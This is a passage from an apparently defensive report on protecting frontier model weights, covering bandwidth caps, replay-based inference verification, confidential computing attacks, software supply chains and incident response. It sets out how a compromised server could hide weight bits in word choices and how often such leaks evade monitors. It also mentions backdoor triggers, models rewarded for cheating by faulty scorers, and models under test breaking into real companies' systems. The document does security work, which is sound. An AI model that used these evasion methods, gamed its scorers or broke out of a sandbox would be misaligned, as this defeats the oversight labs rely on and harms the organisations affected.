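Egress limits suit the training cluster and the checkpoint store well, because neither has to send large amounts of data to the public. Anthropic calls its bandwidth controls preliminary, and expects the limits eventually to be low enough to make stealing the weights undetected very hard. It says that building the controls forced it to find out how data was leaving its systems. It also sees them as a step towards fully isolated networks, should those become necessary.

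Capping total outbound traffic does not protect the weights on inference servers, because any cap high enough to serve customers would also let a thief copy the model. A service that produces a trillion tokens a day, at about four bytes of text per token, sends out four terabytes a day, enough for two complete copies of the model. If the lab capped the total at ten megabits a second, the service could produce only 27 billion tokens a day, about 3 percent of what its customers use.

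Capping each server's output doesn't solve the problem either. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who controls 10,000 servers and leaks a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. For the two-terabyte model, each server would have to send 200 megabytes, about half its normal daily output if the trillion tokens are spread evenly. A cap that allows normal use would therefore allow the leak, so the lab has to check what the answers contain.

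### Checking answers for hidden weights

Raw weights sent in place of answers are easy to detect because they don't look like conversation, so a more skilled thief would hide the data in normal text. At many points in an answer, the model could plausibly continue with any of several words, and a compromised server might output "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1. The customer reads an ordinary answer, while an accomplice who knows the code collects the bits. Rinberg and colleagues note that filters for odd-looking or improbable text miss this, since every word is a reasonable choice.

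The defence works because the model's random choice of words can be reproduced. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the server picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value, the seed. Another machine with the same model, prompt and seed should pick the same tokens. The gateway therefore logs each prompt, answer and seed, and an isolated verification server replays a random sample of them. If the tokens differ, the security team investigates. The verification server can process a finished answer in a single pass, so replaying an answer takes much less computation than writing it did.

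Honest servers don't reproduce their own output exactly. Chips round off their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers, which changes with the load on the server. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is chosen. In the experiments, this left about 2 percent of tokens with more than one plausible choice, and a thief who wants to stay hidden can use only those tokens.

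This sets a limit on the leak that holds however clever the thief is. A position where the verifier would accept *n* different tokens carries at most log₂ *n* bits, so it carries no information if only one token is acceptable and at most one bit if two are. The sum over all positions is the most that anyone could hide in an answer. For a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, Rinberg and colleagues put this limit below 0.5 percent, which slows theft by a factor of more than 200. The theft in their example would take more than 200 days instead of one, and theft from the trillion-token service would take at least 100 days instead of half a day.

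False alarms are a bigger problem than this result suggests. The paper gives its false-positive rate as under 1 percent in one place and 0.01 percent in another. If the trillion-token service replayed one percent of its traffic, it would wrongly flag up to 100 million tokens a day at the higher rate, or one million at the lower rate. No team can investigate that many flags individually, so the lab needs a way to combine many weak signals. Rinberg and colleagues deliberately left that to whoever deploys the system.

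Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested a simple alarm that goes off at the first token in the most serious category of the 2025 token classification. When the attacker didn't know the seed, the alarm went off on every honest stream of answers for all four models, and on none of the streams that carried stolen data. A token can be in the most serious category only if the model ranks it as unlikely. This attacker used only likely tokens, whereas rounding errors in honest streams sometimes produced an unlikely one.

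Their replacement scores whole answers. A mismatch is most innocent when the two leading tokens were almost tied, so the monitor records whether an answer contains a mismatch where the gap was wide. The lab first measures how often that happens on servers it trusts. The monitor then keeps a running score, which starts at 1, and multiplies it after each answer by

1 + λ(*A* − *q*),

where *A* is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, *q* is a cautious upper estimate of the honest rate, and λ is the size of the bet. Suppose that *q* is 10 percent and λ is 5, the largest bet the method allows in that case. An answer with a wide mismatch multiplies the score by 5.5, and an answer without one halves it. On an honest server the average factor is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score has no tendency to grow. On a server that leaks, mismatches are more common and the score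 climbs. Four in a row would take it from 1 to 915.

The alarm sounds at 200. A score that doesn't grow on average has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever getting there, however long the monitor runs. With an allowance for errors in the initial measurement, the total chance of a false alarm is at most 1 percent over the monitor's whole life. (The real monitor averages seven such scores, each for a different width of gap.)

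The monitor caught the attacker without the seed in all 1,000 simulated streams for each model, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. An attacker who knows the seed is harder to catch because he can see which tokens were almost tied and cheat only there. The monitor caught him every time on one Qwen model at 0.026 bits per token, but never within the test's 250 answers on another at 0.030 bits per token. The second model's honest mismatches were messier, which made his cheating harder to detect.

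At a trillion tokens a day, 0.03 bits per token comes to 3.8 gigabytes, so extracting the two-terabyte model would take about 17 months, by which time it might not be worth much. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that small secrets could leak much faster. A 256-bit encryption key would fit into about 8,400 tokens, or a handful of long answers. A thief who had already copied an encrypted checkpoint from a backup could then use the key to decrypt it. It would be a mistake to relax the limits on a file because it is encrypted.

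The monitor's guarantee holds only while the prompts and serving software resemble those the lab measured at the start, and real traffic changes all the time. The experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters. Rinberg and colleagues also assume that the logs are tamper-evident, that the attacker can't predict which answers the lab will replay, that no other channel leads out of the server, and that the verification server can be trusted. That server needs its own copy of the weights, which the lab must also guard. Still, replaying answers is the only one of these controls that works on traffic the lab can't block.

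### Encryption at rest, in transit and in use

Encryption at rest protects stored files, so someone who steals a disk or a backup can't read it without the key. Encryption in transit does the same for data moving between machines, which could be intercepted by tapping a cable. Both are old and cheap, and the Frontier Model Forum recommends standard methods for each. Neither protects the weights once a server has decrypted them for use.

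Confidential computing is meant to protect data in use. The processor sets aside a protected area of memory and encrypts it with keys that are never available to the operating system or the hypervisor, the software a cloud provider uses to run its customers' virtual machines. The hardware also signs a statement of which program it started, which is called attestation. A key management system can require this statement before it releases the key to the weights. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how this extends to AI chips. Intel's version protects the main processor, Nvidia's protects the GPU, and the hardware encrypts the links between them.

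The weights are still readable somewhere, but sources disagree about whether that includes GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid, who work for a confidential computing company, say the weights stay encrypted even there. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a study of Nvidia's design, says code and data must be in plaintext in GPU memory to be processed. If so, the weights there are protected only by blocking access to them, and that protection is only as good as the hardware and firmware that enforce it. The study also criticizes Nvidia for publishing too little for outsiders to judge whether the design would withstand attack. This criticism fits open design, another of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles, under which a mechanism should depend on secret keys and not on the ignorance of attackers.

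Nvidia's protection depends on the main processor's, which researchers have broken repeatedly since 2025 with an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. WireTap and Battering RAM worked against an older generation of memory. TEE.fail extended this to the current generation in October 2025, and the researchers told SecurityWeek that it also breaks the attestation of Nvidia's GPUs. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes an interposer system built from parts that cost $159. The system silently discards some of what the processor writes to memory, and the processor can't detect that the data it later reads back is stale. On Intel's system, the team could forge the attestation so that a tampered machine passed as a trusted one.

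All of these attacks require physical access to the server. In its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel kept its position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. A threat model can legitimately exclude them, but the exclusion is hard to reconcile with the main reason for buying the technology, which is to keep out the cloud provider. De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that a dishonest technician, a supplier who tampers with a shipment or a government with a legal order could get the brief access needed for an interposer.

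*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) traces the TEE.fail and Battering RAM attacks to the way current processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result, so an attacker can learn about the data by comparing results. Fixing this requires changing the processor, and Sakurai doesn't consider it realistic to wait for that as of 2026. He suggests relying on guarded data centres in the meantime and adding a certificate that proves which organisation manages a particular machine. The extra check took about five milliseconds in his prototype. It stops attackers from passing off a server on their own premises as one in a guarded data centre, but it doesn't protect against people who work in the data centre, whom Sakurai excludes from his threat model.

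Two other recent attacks need only software, so guards wouldn't have stopped them. *Mior* (2026) describes how a malicious hypervisor can read and change the memory of a protected virtual machine on AMD's system, or forge its attestation. *SKYFALL* describes another way for privileged software on AMD processors to extract data from such machines. An attacker who has taken over a cloud provider's management layer may well have the privileged access these attacks require.

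The connection to a protected machine is another weak point. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found a way to divert connections that rely on attestation. The client verifies a genuine server but sends its encrypted data to a compromised one. The team tested seven methods of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the diversion.

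Confidential computing is probably worth having as one layer among several. Without it, any administrator with enough rights on the host can read the weights. It forces an attacker to get physical access to the server or exploit a flaw that the manufacturer hasn't fixed, which excludes most criminals and most employees. But a lab shouldn't assume that its cloud provider can't get into an attested machine. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among priorities for AI security and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth, which suggests that they don't consider today's processors sufficient.

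### The cost to researchers

Slower computation is the easiest drawback of confidential computing to measure. Asad and Grunseid ran the same workloads with and without confidential computing on one server with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. Serving a model was about 1 to 3 percent slower when they configured the software well, and 30 to 40 percent slower when they didn't. Training was 10 to 13 percent slower, because GPUs exchange far more data during training and the hardware has to encrypt all of it. That would add at least ten days to a hundred-day training run. A frontier training run uses thousands of servers, so the slowdown for a lab could be larger.

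Confidential mode also disables detailed GPU profiling, because a profiler could leak protected data. People who make training code faster depend on profiling, so they would need separate machines without the protection and without any valuable weights.

Waiting for approval takes up researchers' time. If 200 researchers each make two requests a day and wait ten minutes for each, together they spend 67 hours a day waiting, about 4 percent of their working time, not counting the interruptions to approvers. If the only approver is asleep in another time zone, the wait can last overnight. Blocking outbound traffic also delays researchers, because they can no longer install new software packages straight from the internet and have to wait for an internal copy.

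Anthropic says, without giving a measurement, that its extra reviews of code changes did not significantly slow engineering, partly because its model Claude helps review routine changes. Gekker and colleagues warn that overly restrictive personnel security can slow research, create single points of failure and make a lab less attractive to talented people. These drawbacks seem real, but a lab can avoid a good part of them by running most experiments on smaller models, or through an interface that returns only the results a researcher needs. Few people would then have to request access to the frontier weights.

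If a lab's controls are too slow, they also become weaker, because teams with deadlines ask for exceptions that often remain after the deadline has passed. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of psychological acceptability is that protection should be easy enough for people to use correctly out of habit. When Anthropic activated its stronger safeguards, it published a list of unfinished work that begins with "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls".

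## Secure development and the software supply chain

Every control around the weights depends on software. An inference server loads the weights without human approval, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in its loading program, or inserts code into it, gets whatever access that program has. Software companies guard against this with a secure development lifecycle like Microsoft's. They also have to monitor their supply chain, which is the outside code, hardware, cloud services and contractors that a system depends on. A lab's supply chain is long because its programs run on open-source frameworks, cluster schedulers and chip makers' drivers.

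### What each stage demands

The usual reference is NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, SP 800-218. Its companion document, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (SP 800-218A; Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), extends it to the training of AI models. The table sorts their main tasks by stage.

| Stage | General task | Addition for AI models |
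|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Write down the security requirements for the software and the machines used to build it, and pass them on to suppliers | Include model development in those requirements |
| Design review | Model the threats, and have a qualified person who did not work on the design check it | Add poisoned training data and theft of weights to the threats |
| Coding | Follow secure coding practices, and review or scan the code | Log and check prompts and outputs; scan model files for malware and backdoors |
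| Testing | Test the running program for flaws | Test again whenever the model is retrained or gets new data sources |
| Release | Give users a way to verify the software, and keep a record of its origins | Sign the model and every change to it; record the training libraries and pipelines |
| Maintenance | Look for new flaws, fix them and find their root causes | Decide in advance when to withdraw a model or return to an older version |

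Security work generally takes less effort the earlier a team does it, and the difference can be very large for a model. An engineer can correct a bad line in a serving program in an afternoon, but removing the effects of poisoned data may mean repeating months of training. Booth and colleagues therefore tell developers to consider the time and expense of rebuilding a model when they plan their response to a flaw.

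The companion adds a separate task for protecting weights. Developers should keep them apart from training data, monitor them continuously for tampering and leaks, and add protections in proportion to the risk, such as encryption, digital signatures, approval by several people and networks with no outside connection. People and programs should have only indirect access to weights. Booth and colleagues also suggest that developers consider preventing all human access, which few research teams could accept today. Developers should store reward models, which score a model's answers during training, separately from the model and the data. Somebody who can alter the scoring can change what the model learns without touching its weights.

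The companion asks developers to check where their training data came from, look for signs of poisoning or tampering before using it, and list any data whose origin they don't know. That list could be very long for a model trained on a large part of the public web, so training data is probably the largest input that a lab accepts without being able to verify it.

The companion has limits as a standard for labs. It is explicitly not a checklist, and it leaves out the deployment and operation of AI systems, so it doesn't cover most of the work of running inference servers safely. It also gives low priority to the task covering safe file formats for models, and recommends only that developers consider using one. That seems too lenient for a lab, given the harm an unsafe model file can do.

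### Where the standards stand now

NIST is revising its general framework for secure software development. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), a draft published in December 2025, adds two practices, one on continuous improvement and one on robust, well-tested updates. NIST planned to finish it by 31 March 2026, but its *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF* page, updated on 13 April, still listed version 1.1 as final.

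NIST is also preparing overlays, which select and adapt controls from its SP 800-53 catalogue for particular kinds of AI system. These would turn the companion's general advice into controls that an auditor could test. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (2025) lists five proposed overlays, including one for AI developers. The project took this name in October 2026, after an executive order told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The overlay furthest along, for predictive AI, had reached an annotated outline by January 2026. Labs that want a detailed overlay today have to use a private one, such as the SL5 specification.

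Until January 2026, companies that sold software to US federal agencies had to attest that they followed a subset of the framework. The White House budget office then cancelled the requirement, calling it "unproven and burdensome" (quoted in Mayer Brown, *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda*, 2026). Lipner, who heads the software industry group SAFECode, disagreed in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* (2026). He thinks any company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the framework anyway. If he is right, the rule added little work for mature companies, and its loss matters most for the others. The labs' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, says only that its members "should consider adhering" to the framework and its companion.

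### Model files that run code

A model checkpoint can contain code as well as data. PyTorch, the most widely used training framework, has traditionally saved models with pickle, Python's built-in tool for storing objects. A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding those objects, and the instructions can call other functions on the computer that loads the file. Loading a malicious file can therefore run an attacker's commands with all the permissions of the person or program that loaded it.

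Labs regularly download other people's models for comparison and experiments. In *Position*, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) list supply-chain risks of open models, including an attacker replacing a model with malware. They say that real attacks have already exploited some of these risks. If a researcher opens a file replaced this way on a machine that can read the checkpoint store, the attacker may be able to read the store too.

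The best remedy is a format with nothing to execute. Safetensors, developed by the model-sharing company Hugging Face, stores only the numbers and a description of their layout. PyTorch instead added a restricted mode that refuses most instructions, and made it the default in version 2.6 in January 2025. Three months later, its maintainers disclosed a critical flaw in earlier versions that let a malicious file run code even in restricted mode. A lab can avoid this class of problem by converting outside models to a safe format on an isolated machine and setting its servers to reject all other formats. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group whose contributors include Google, Microsoft and Nvidia staff, gives a ban on pickle files as an example of such a rule in its guide *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025).

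Scanning is a weaker defence. A scanner can find suspicious instructions in a file, but a backdoor in the weights is made of ordinary numbers and contains no such instructions. For example, a model could be trained to write insecure code when a certain phrase appears. Booth and colleagues tell developers to scan for backdoors but acknowledge that some models are too complex to inspect thoroughly.

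### Flaws in the software underneath

Three documented flaws show how exposed the layers below the model can be. The severity scores are on a standard 0-to-10 scale.

Ray, an open-source program from Anyscale, spreads work across a cluster of machines, and OpenAI has used it to train its largest models. Its interface for submitting jobs required no login, so anyone who could reach it over the network could run programs on the cluster. After researchers reported this in 2023, the missing login received a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. Anyscale disputed that it was a flaw, because Ray's documentation told users to run it only inside a trusted network. In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been exploiting internet-facing Ray clusters for at least seven months. The attackers had access to passwords and cloud credentials, and used the machines to mine cryptocurrency.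 Ray gained optional token authentication only in late 2025.

Anyscale had stated its assumption openly, as good threat modeling requires, but thousands of users had violated it. The assumption also suits a lab poorly. Under zero trust, being inside the network doesn't entitle anyone to run a job, and an intruder who has compromised one researcher's laptop may already be inside.

The Nvidia Container Toolkit lets containers use GPUs. A container packages a program with the libraries it needs and isolates it from other programs on the same machine, but all the containers on a machine share one operating system. In September 2024 the security company Wiz reported a flaw, rated 9.0 out of 10 for severity, that let a malicious container escape and access the host machine's files. Containers on a shared machine may belong to different customers or teams, so one hostile container could expose all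 the others. Nvidia released an incomplete fix 25 days after the report and a second fix in February 2025. A lab that runs model-written code in containers with this toolkit relies on it to help isolate that code.

The third case is a chain of flaws in Triton, Nvidia's open-source program for serving models, which Wiz reported to Nvidia in May 2025. An outsider without a login could use the chain to take full control of a server, and Wiz named theft of the model among the possible consequences. The most serious flaw had a severity score of 8.1 out of 10. Nvidia published a fix on 4 August, 81 days after the report. The chain is a real example of the attack tree's "flaw in the serving software", although nobody has shown that an attacker used it to steal a frontier model.

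A security fix protects only the machines that install it. A lab can update inference servers a few at a time while the rest keep answering users. Updating the drivers under a training run means pausing thousands of chips, so a lab may be tempted to wait until the run ends, which may take months. For urgent updates, it can instead stop the run and restart from a checkpoint, as it already can after a hardware failure. The lab also needs an inventory of which machines run which versions, or it will spend the first days after a vulnerability is announced looking for the affected machines.

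Research code often becomes production code without anyone deciding that it should. A researcher writes a script to convert checkpoints between formats, colleagues copy it, and a year later every released model passes through it. Nobody has reviewed the script, and it may still be in the researcher's personal folder, where anyone with that person's login can change it. Requiring full review for every experiment would be wasteful, but a lab can set review requirements according to where the code's output is used, and have production servers reject any checkpoint that did not come through an approved process. The servers will then reject the script's output the first time somebody uses it for a release, and the team will have to review the script.

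### Following a checkpoint from training to server

To reject unapproved files, a server must be able to check where a file came from. Provenance is a record of how a piece of software was made, from which inputs and on which machines. The best-known scheme for it is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an open specification with four levels for the build process, which turns source code into a program. The table follows SLSA's *Build* page.

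| Level | Requirement | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Build L0 | None | Nothing |
| Build L1 | A record of how the package was built | Mistakes, such as releasing the wrong version; anyone can forge the record |
| Build L2 | A hosted build platform creates and signs the record | Tampering after the build |
| Build L3 | The platform also isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key away from the build's own steps | Tampering during the build, including by insiders and people with stolen credentials |

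The SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, shows why the last step matters. Intruders changed the company's network-management software while its build system was compiling it. SolarWinds then signed the altered software and sent it to thousands of customers, where it passed signature checks because the signature was genuine.

SLSA (2025) added separate levels for source code in version 1.2, released in November 2025. At the highest level, Source Level 4, two trusted people must review every change to the protected version of the code. Levels for the build environment and for dependencies were still in development then, which leaves a gap for a lab that relies heavily on outside code.

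Google (2023) proposed applying SLSA to machine-learning models, with the training job in the role of the build. For the two-terabyte model used in earlier examples, a strict version would work like this:

1. Two people review a change to the training code. The build system compiles it into a container and signs a record that names the exact source version.
2. The training platform checks that record before it starts the job. It also notes a digest of the training data and of any earlier checkpoint. A digest is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if even one bit of the file changes.
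3. When the job finishes, the platform computes a digest for each of the checkpoint's files, lists them all in a manifest and signs it. The training code never has access to the signing key.
4. A later job fine-tunes the model. It verifies the first manifest, and its own signed record names the first checkpoint as its parent. Rounding the weights to a smaller format changes every file, so that step needs a new record too.
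5. The evaluation team signs a statement that the model with this digest passed its tests.
6. An inference server receives the files. It checks that the signatures come from identities it trusts, recomputes every digest and compares it with the manifest. It loads the weights only if everything matches.

The platform should sign the model as soon as training ends. The Coalition for Secure AI points out that an insider could otherwise alter the model between training and publication, and the later signature would cover the altered version. The signature should be checked just before the server reads the files into memory. One processor core that checks two gigabytes a second would need about 17 minutes for two terabytes, but 64 cores working on separate files would need about 16 seconds.

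Since March 2025, Nvidia has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue. Signing the finished files is the first of three maturity levels in the Coalition's guide. The second links each model to its parents (step 4), and the third adds detailed records that software can check against a policy (steps 5 and 6).

A provenance record is weaker evidence for a model than for ordinary software. People can sometimes check a small program's record by rebuilding the program from source and comparing the results. Nobody will repeat a training run that cost a hundred million dollars, and rounding differences between chips would probably produce different weights anyway. Everyone therefore has to trust the record the training platform produced. A signature on that record proves only who made it, and a model with a complete and accurate record can still contain a backdoor from poisoned data.

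Signing the weights does not stop a thief from copying them. The signed record of the serving program matters more for preventing theft. A server gets the decryption key by proving which program it is running, but this proof is useful only if the lab knows what is in the program. If an intruder has added a line that leaks weights, and the build system has approved the altered version, the key management system will release the key as usual.

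### Training environments and test sandboxes

Models increasingly learn by doing tasks inside training environments, which are programs that present a problem, let the model act and score the result. Evaluation sandboxes are similar programs used for testing. Teams often treat both as research material that anyone may edit, but these programs run model-written code on the lab's machines and affect how a model behaves or whether the lab releases it.

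Three mistakes are easy to make. A faulty scoring program can reward a model for cheating, and training then builds the habit into its weights. A credential left in an environment gives the model unintended access. A wrong network setting can connect a sandbox to the internet, as happened in 2026 when models under test broke into real companies' systems.

These are ordinary software faults, and the usual remedy is change control. Under this approach, each environment has an owner and a version number, a second person reviews changes, automated tests run before use, and the lab can return to the previous version. Booth and colleagues support this by including training environments among the development environments that need strong protection. They ask developers to separate these environments, limit access to training pipelines, continuously scan for exposed passwords, and monitor changes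 to models.

The most useful automated test for a sandbox is probably also the simplest: before each run, a small program inside the sandbox tries to reach an outside address, and the run stops if it succeeds. The test should repeat during long runs, because someone may change the network after the start. A lab also needs a record of which environment version trained which checkpoint, so that if it later finds a faulty scorer, it can identify the affected models. Labs can have hundreds of environments that change daily, so introducing all this at once would be disruptive. Anthropic's temporary freeze on training-environment changes in 2026 gives some idea of how disruptive.

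### When models write most of the code

Code review relies on code taking longer to write than to read, but coding agents write code faster than people can read it. Suppose a lab's engineers used to make 1,000 changes a day, and each took 15 minutes to review carefully. Reviewing them all took 250 hours, the full working day of about 31 people. If agents raise the number to 5,000 changes a day, the lab needs about 156 full-time reviewers. It will probably review less carefully or let models do much of the reviewing.

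The existing standards make no separate provision for AI-written code. Booth and colleagues deliberately don't distinguish it from human-written code, because they assume that developers will check all code for flaws. That is sound as a rule about quality, but a lab still has to decide who counts as the author. According to SLSA's *Source* page, Level 4 is for organisations that want protection from "unilateral changes". If an engineer asks an agent for a change and then approves it, the log shows an author and a reviewer, but only one person was involved. An attacker with that engineer's login could do the same. The engineer should therefore count as the author, and another person should approve the change.

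There is good evidence that AI-written code can be insecure. The security company Veracode (2025) gave more than 100 models 80 coding tasks, and 45 percent of the solutions contained a known type of flaw. Newer and larger models wrote more code that worked, but it was not noticeably more secure. The figure is a poor estimate of the flaw rate in a lab's code today, because the models date from 2025 or earlier and the tasks were chosen because they could be solved insecurely. The results do show that code can pass its functional tests and still be unsafe, and a hurried reviewer is likely to approve such code.

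Agents also choose dependencies. Spracklen and colleagues (2025) had 16 models generate 576,000 code samples and found more than 200,000 different names of nonexistent software packages. Commercial models invented at least 5 percent of the packages they recommended, and open models over 21 percent. An attacker can register one of these names and wait for an agent to install the package. A lab whose machines install packages only from an internal, approved collection is much safer, because an invented name fails to install.

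There is also concrete evidence that AI can make software more secure. In the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, seven teams' automated systems searched large open-source programs in which the organisers had planted 70 flaws. Together they found 54 and correctly repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. The average cost was about $152 per task. Few labs could afford to have human experts search all their code that thoroughly, let alone repeat the search after each change. Agents could also do much of the dull work that teams put off, such as updating old libraries or rewriting research scripts that have ended up in production.

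AI code review helps a lab more when the reviewing model fails independently of the model that wrote the code. If both are copies of one model, they may overlook the same mistakes. Text hidden in a file might also mislead both. A reviewing model from a different developer would help, as would conventional scanners, which don't follow instructions in the files they scan.

People can then concentrate on the most important changes. Booth and colleagues suggest requiring human approval above a risk threshold, and for a lab the natural basis for that threshold is what the code can access. A change to a plotting script can be merged after a model reviews it. Two people should still read any code that loads weights, handles keys, builds the serving container or sets a sandbox's network access, and the agent that wrote the code should not be able to change this rule.

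## Detecting, containing and recovering from an intrusion

Even a lab with every control described so far should expect an intruder to get in sometimes, so it needs to plan its response in advance. Security teams call this incident response, and the usual reference is NIST's Special Publication 800-61. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is its third revision and a complete rewrite.

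The previous version of NIST's incident response guide, from 2012, described a cycle of preparation, detection, containment and review. A separate team did the work and usually finished within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so Nelson and colleagues recommend spreading the work across the whole organisation, using the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, such as setting policy and knowing which machines and data the organisation has. Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. Staff should often share lessons as soon as they learn them, without waiting for recovery to end.

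The new version leaves out detailed instructions because techniques change too fast for a fixed document. Organisations can write their own playbooks, which list the steps for a particular kind of incident. Labs seem to need better playbooks. The leaders Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked response frameworks and playbooks third for cost-effectiveness among priorities for AI security.

### An alert at 2:10 in the morning

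In this invented case, the lab's two-terabyte model sits in the checkpoint store as 400 files of five gigabytes each. At 2:10 one morning, the monitoring system raises an alert because a researcher's account has copied 60 of these files to a research machine since 1:30. The account normally reads a few files a day, during working hours.

The analyst on duty starts with triage, checking whether the incident is real and how urgent it is. Researchers sometimes work late, and this account has access until morning for an experiment a colleague approved the previous afternoon, but no experiment is running. The analyst phones the researcher rather than messaging him, because an intruder might be reading the lab's chat, and the call wakes him up. Nelson and colleagues suggest ranking incidents by factors such as the importance of the asset and whether the organisation can recover from the damage.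 Nobody can recover stolen weights, so the analyst gives this incident top priority.

The next step is to isolate the intruder. Responders sometimes delay this to study him, but Nelson and colleagues warn that he may use the time to break into other systems. The delay is rarely worth the risk when weights are at stake. At 2:20 the analyst blocks all outgoing traffic from the research network, since the intruder may control more than one machine there. The research machine loses its connection but stays switched on, because turning it off would erase its memory.

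The analyst revokes credentials at the same moment, so that an intruder who loses one login can't quickly switch to another. This covers the researcher's open sessions, his laptop's certificate, any keys stored on the research machine and the credentials of any agents he started. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recommends much the same first steps for compromised AI agents, and adds making shared storage read-only. These steps help even when nobody yet knows where the intruder is.

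The lab caps traffic leaving the research network at ten megabits a second, so at most 3.75 gigabytes, about 0.2 percent of the model, could have left in those 50 minutes. An uncapped gigabit link could have carried 375 gigabytes in the same time.

The team then preserves evidence by copying the machine's memory and disks, storing the logs where nobody can alter them, and writing down each action it takes. If agents ran on the machine, the team also needs their startup prompts, stored memories, tool descriptions and settings. An intruder may have tampered with any of these, and comparing model weights alone would not reveal the tampering.

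The evidence shows that malware has been on the researcher's laptop for 21 days, and that an analyst closed a routine alert about it on the first day. At ten megabits a second, 21 days is long enough to send out 2.3 terabytes, which is more than the whole model, so the team must check three weeks of logs before it can rely on the figure of 3.75 gigabytes. The logs show no earlier reads of the checkpoint files and no unusual traffic, but a lab that kept logs for only two weeks could not have ruled out a complete theft.

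*M-Trends 2026*, the annual report of Google's incident-response business Mandiant, advises treating routine malware alerts as high-priority warnings (Kutscher, 2026). Criminals who specialise in breaking in often pass their access to a second group. The median time from break-in to handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

To recover, the team rebuilds the laptop and the research machine from clean copies and compares every checkpoint with its signed manifest. It replaces the credentials, then restores network access in stages. If the intruder had altered a checkpoint on the first day, the lab might have to throw away three weeks of training. Replacing the hardware of a training cluster would be daunting, but Nelson and colleagues say an organisation may have to replace the hardware of every compromised system if the intruder is very sophisticated.

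Recovery also depends on backups, which ransomware groups now deliberately destroy. *Compositional Threat Analysis* recommends keeping at least one recovery copy offline or under separate administration. Each such copy gives a lab another set of model weights to protect.

While this work is still going on, the lab starts informing its leadership, the cloud provider and any affected partners. It calls the police if the incident meets criteria it set beforehand. The law may also require a report to a regulator. Other labs would benefit from a warning, since the same intruder may be targeting them too. Gekker and colleagues point out that existing channels were not built to share information about AI-specific incidents between competing labs, so a failure at one often stays unknown to the others until it happens again. They suggest a dedicated sharing centre like those in finance and energy.

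The case ends with an after-action report on what happened, what the team did and what it learned. This one should explain why access approved for an afternoon's experiment lasted all night, why the alert came only after 60 files, and why somebody closed the malware alert.

### Detection has to beat copying

A company can limit the damage from a stolen customer database by changing passwords, but a lab can't revoke stolen model weights. Containment helps only if it starts before the thief has a usable copy, so the lab has to detect the theft faster than the thief can copy the model.

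In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, the median dwell time (how long an intruder was inside before anyone noticed) was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For espionage, it was 122 days. Intruders using one espionage tool, BRICKSTORM, stayed for nearly 400 days.

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) offers a simple way to compare the two times. If the lab has the same chance *p* of noticing the thief each day, and copying takes *T* days, the thief finishes unnoticed with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. A median of 14 days corresponds to a daily chance of 4.8 percent, and a median of 122 days to 0.57 percent. The table applies this to the two-terabyte model.

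| Limit on outgoing data | What the thief copies | Copying time | Success if median detection takes 14 days | Success if it takes 122 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (1 gigabit a second) | Full model | 4.4 hours | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10 megabits a second | Full model | 18.5 days | 40% | 90% |
| 10 megabits a second | Compressed 16 times | 28 hours | 94% | 99% |
| 1 megabit a second | Full model | 185 days | 0.01% | 35% |
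| 1 megabit a second | Compressed 16 times | 11.6 days | 56% | 94% |
| 5% of the model's size a year | Compressed 16 times | 15 months | Near zero | 7% |

Without a cap on transfer speed, a lab that detects intruders at these speeds has almost no chance of stopping the theft. A cap of ten megabits a second gives it a reasonable chance against an ordinary intruder who copies the full model, but very little chance if the intruder compresses the file first.

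The compression figure comes from Brown and colleagues. Ordinary compression has to leave a model that runs efficiently, whereas a thief can accept a badly damaged copy and repair it later with extra training. The researchers compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters to about one-sixteenth of its size and lost only 1.6 percent on a broad knowledge test. A model with seven billion parameters, compressed by a similar amount but given far less repair training, scored 48.5 percent, compared with roughly 70 for the original. Nobody has published such a test on a frontier model, so the compressed rows show what a cautious lab should plan for. RAND likewise advises labs to assume that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than its file.

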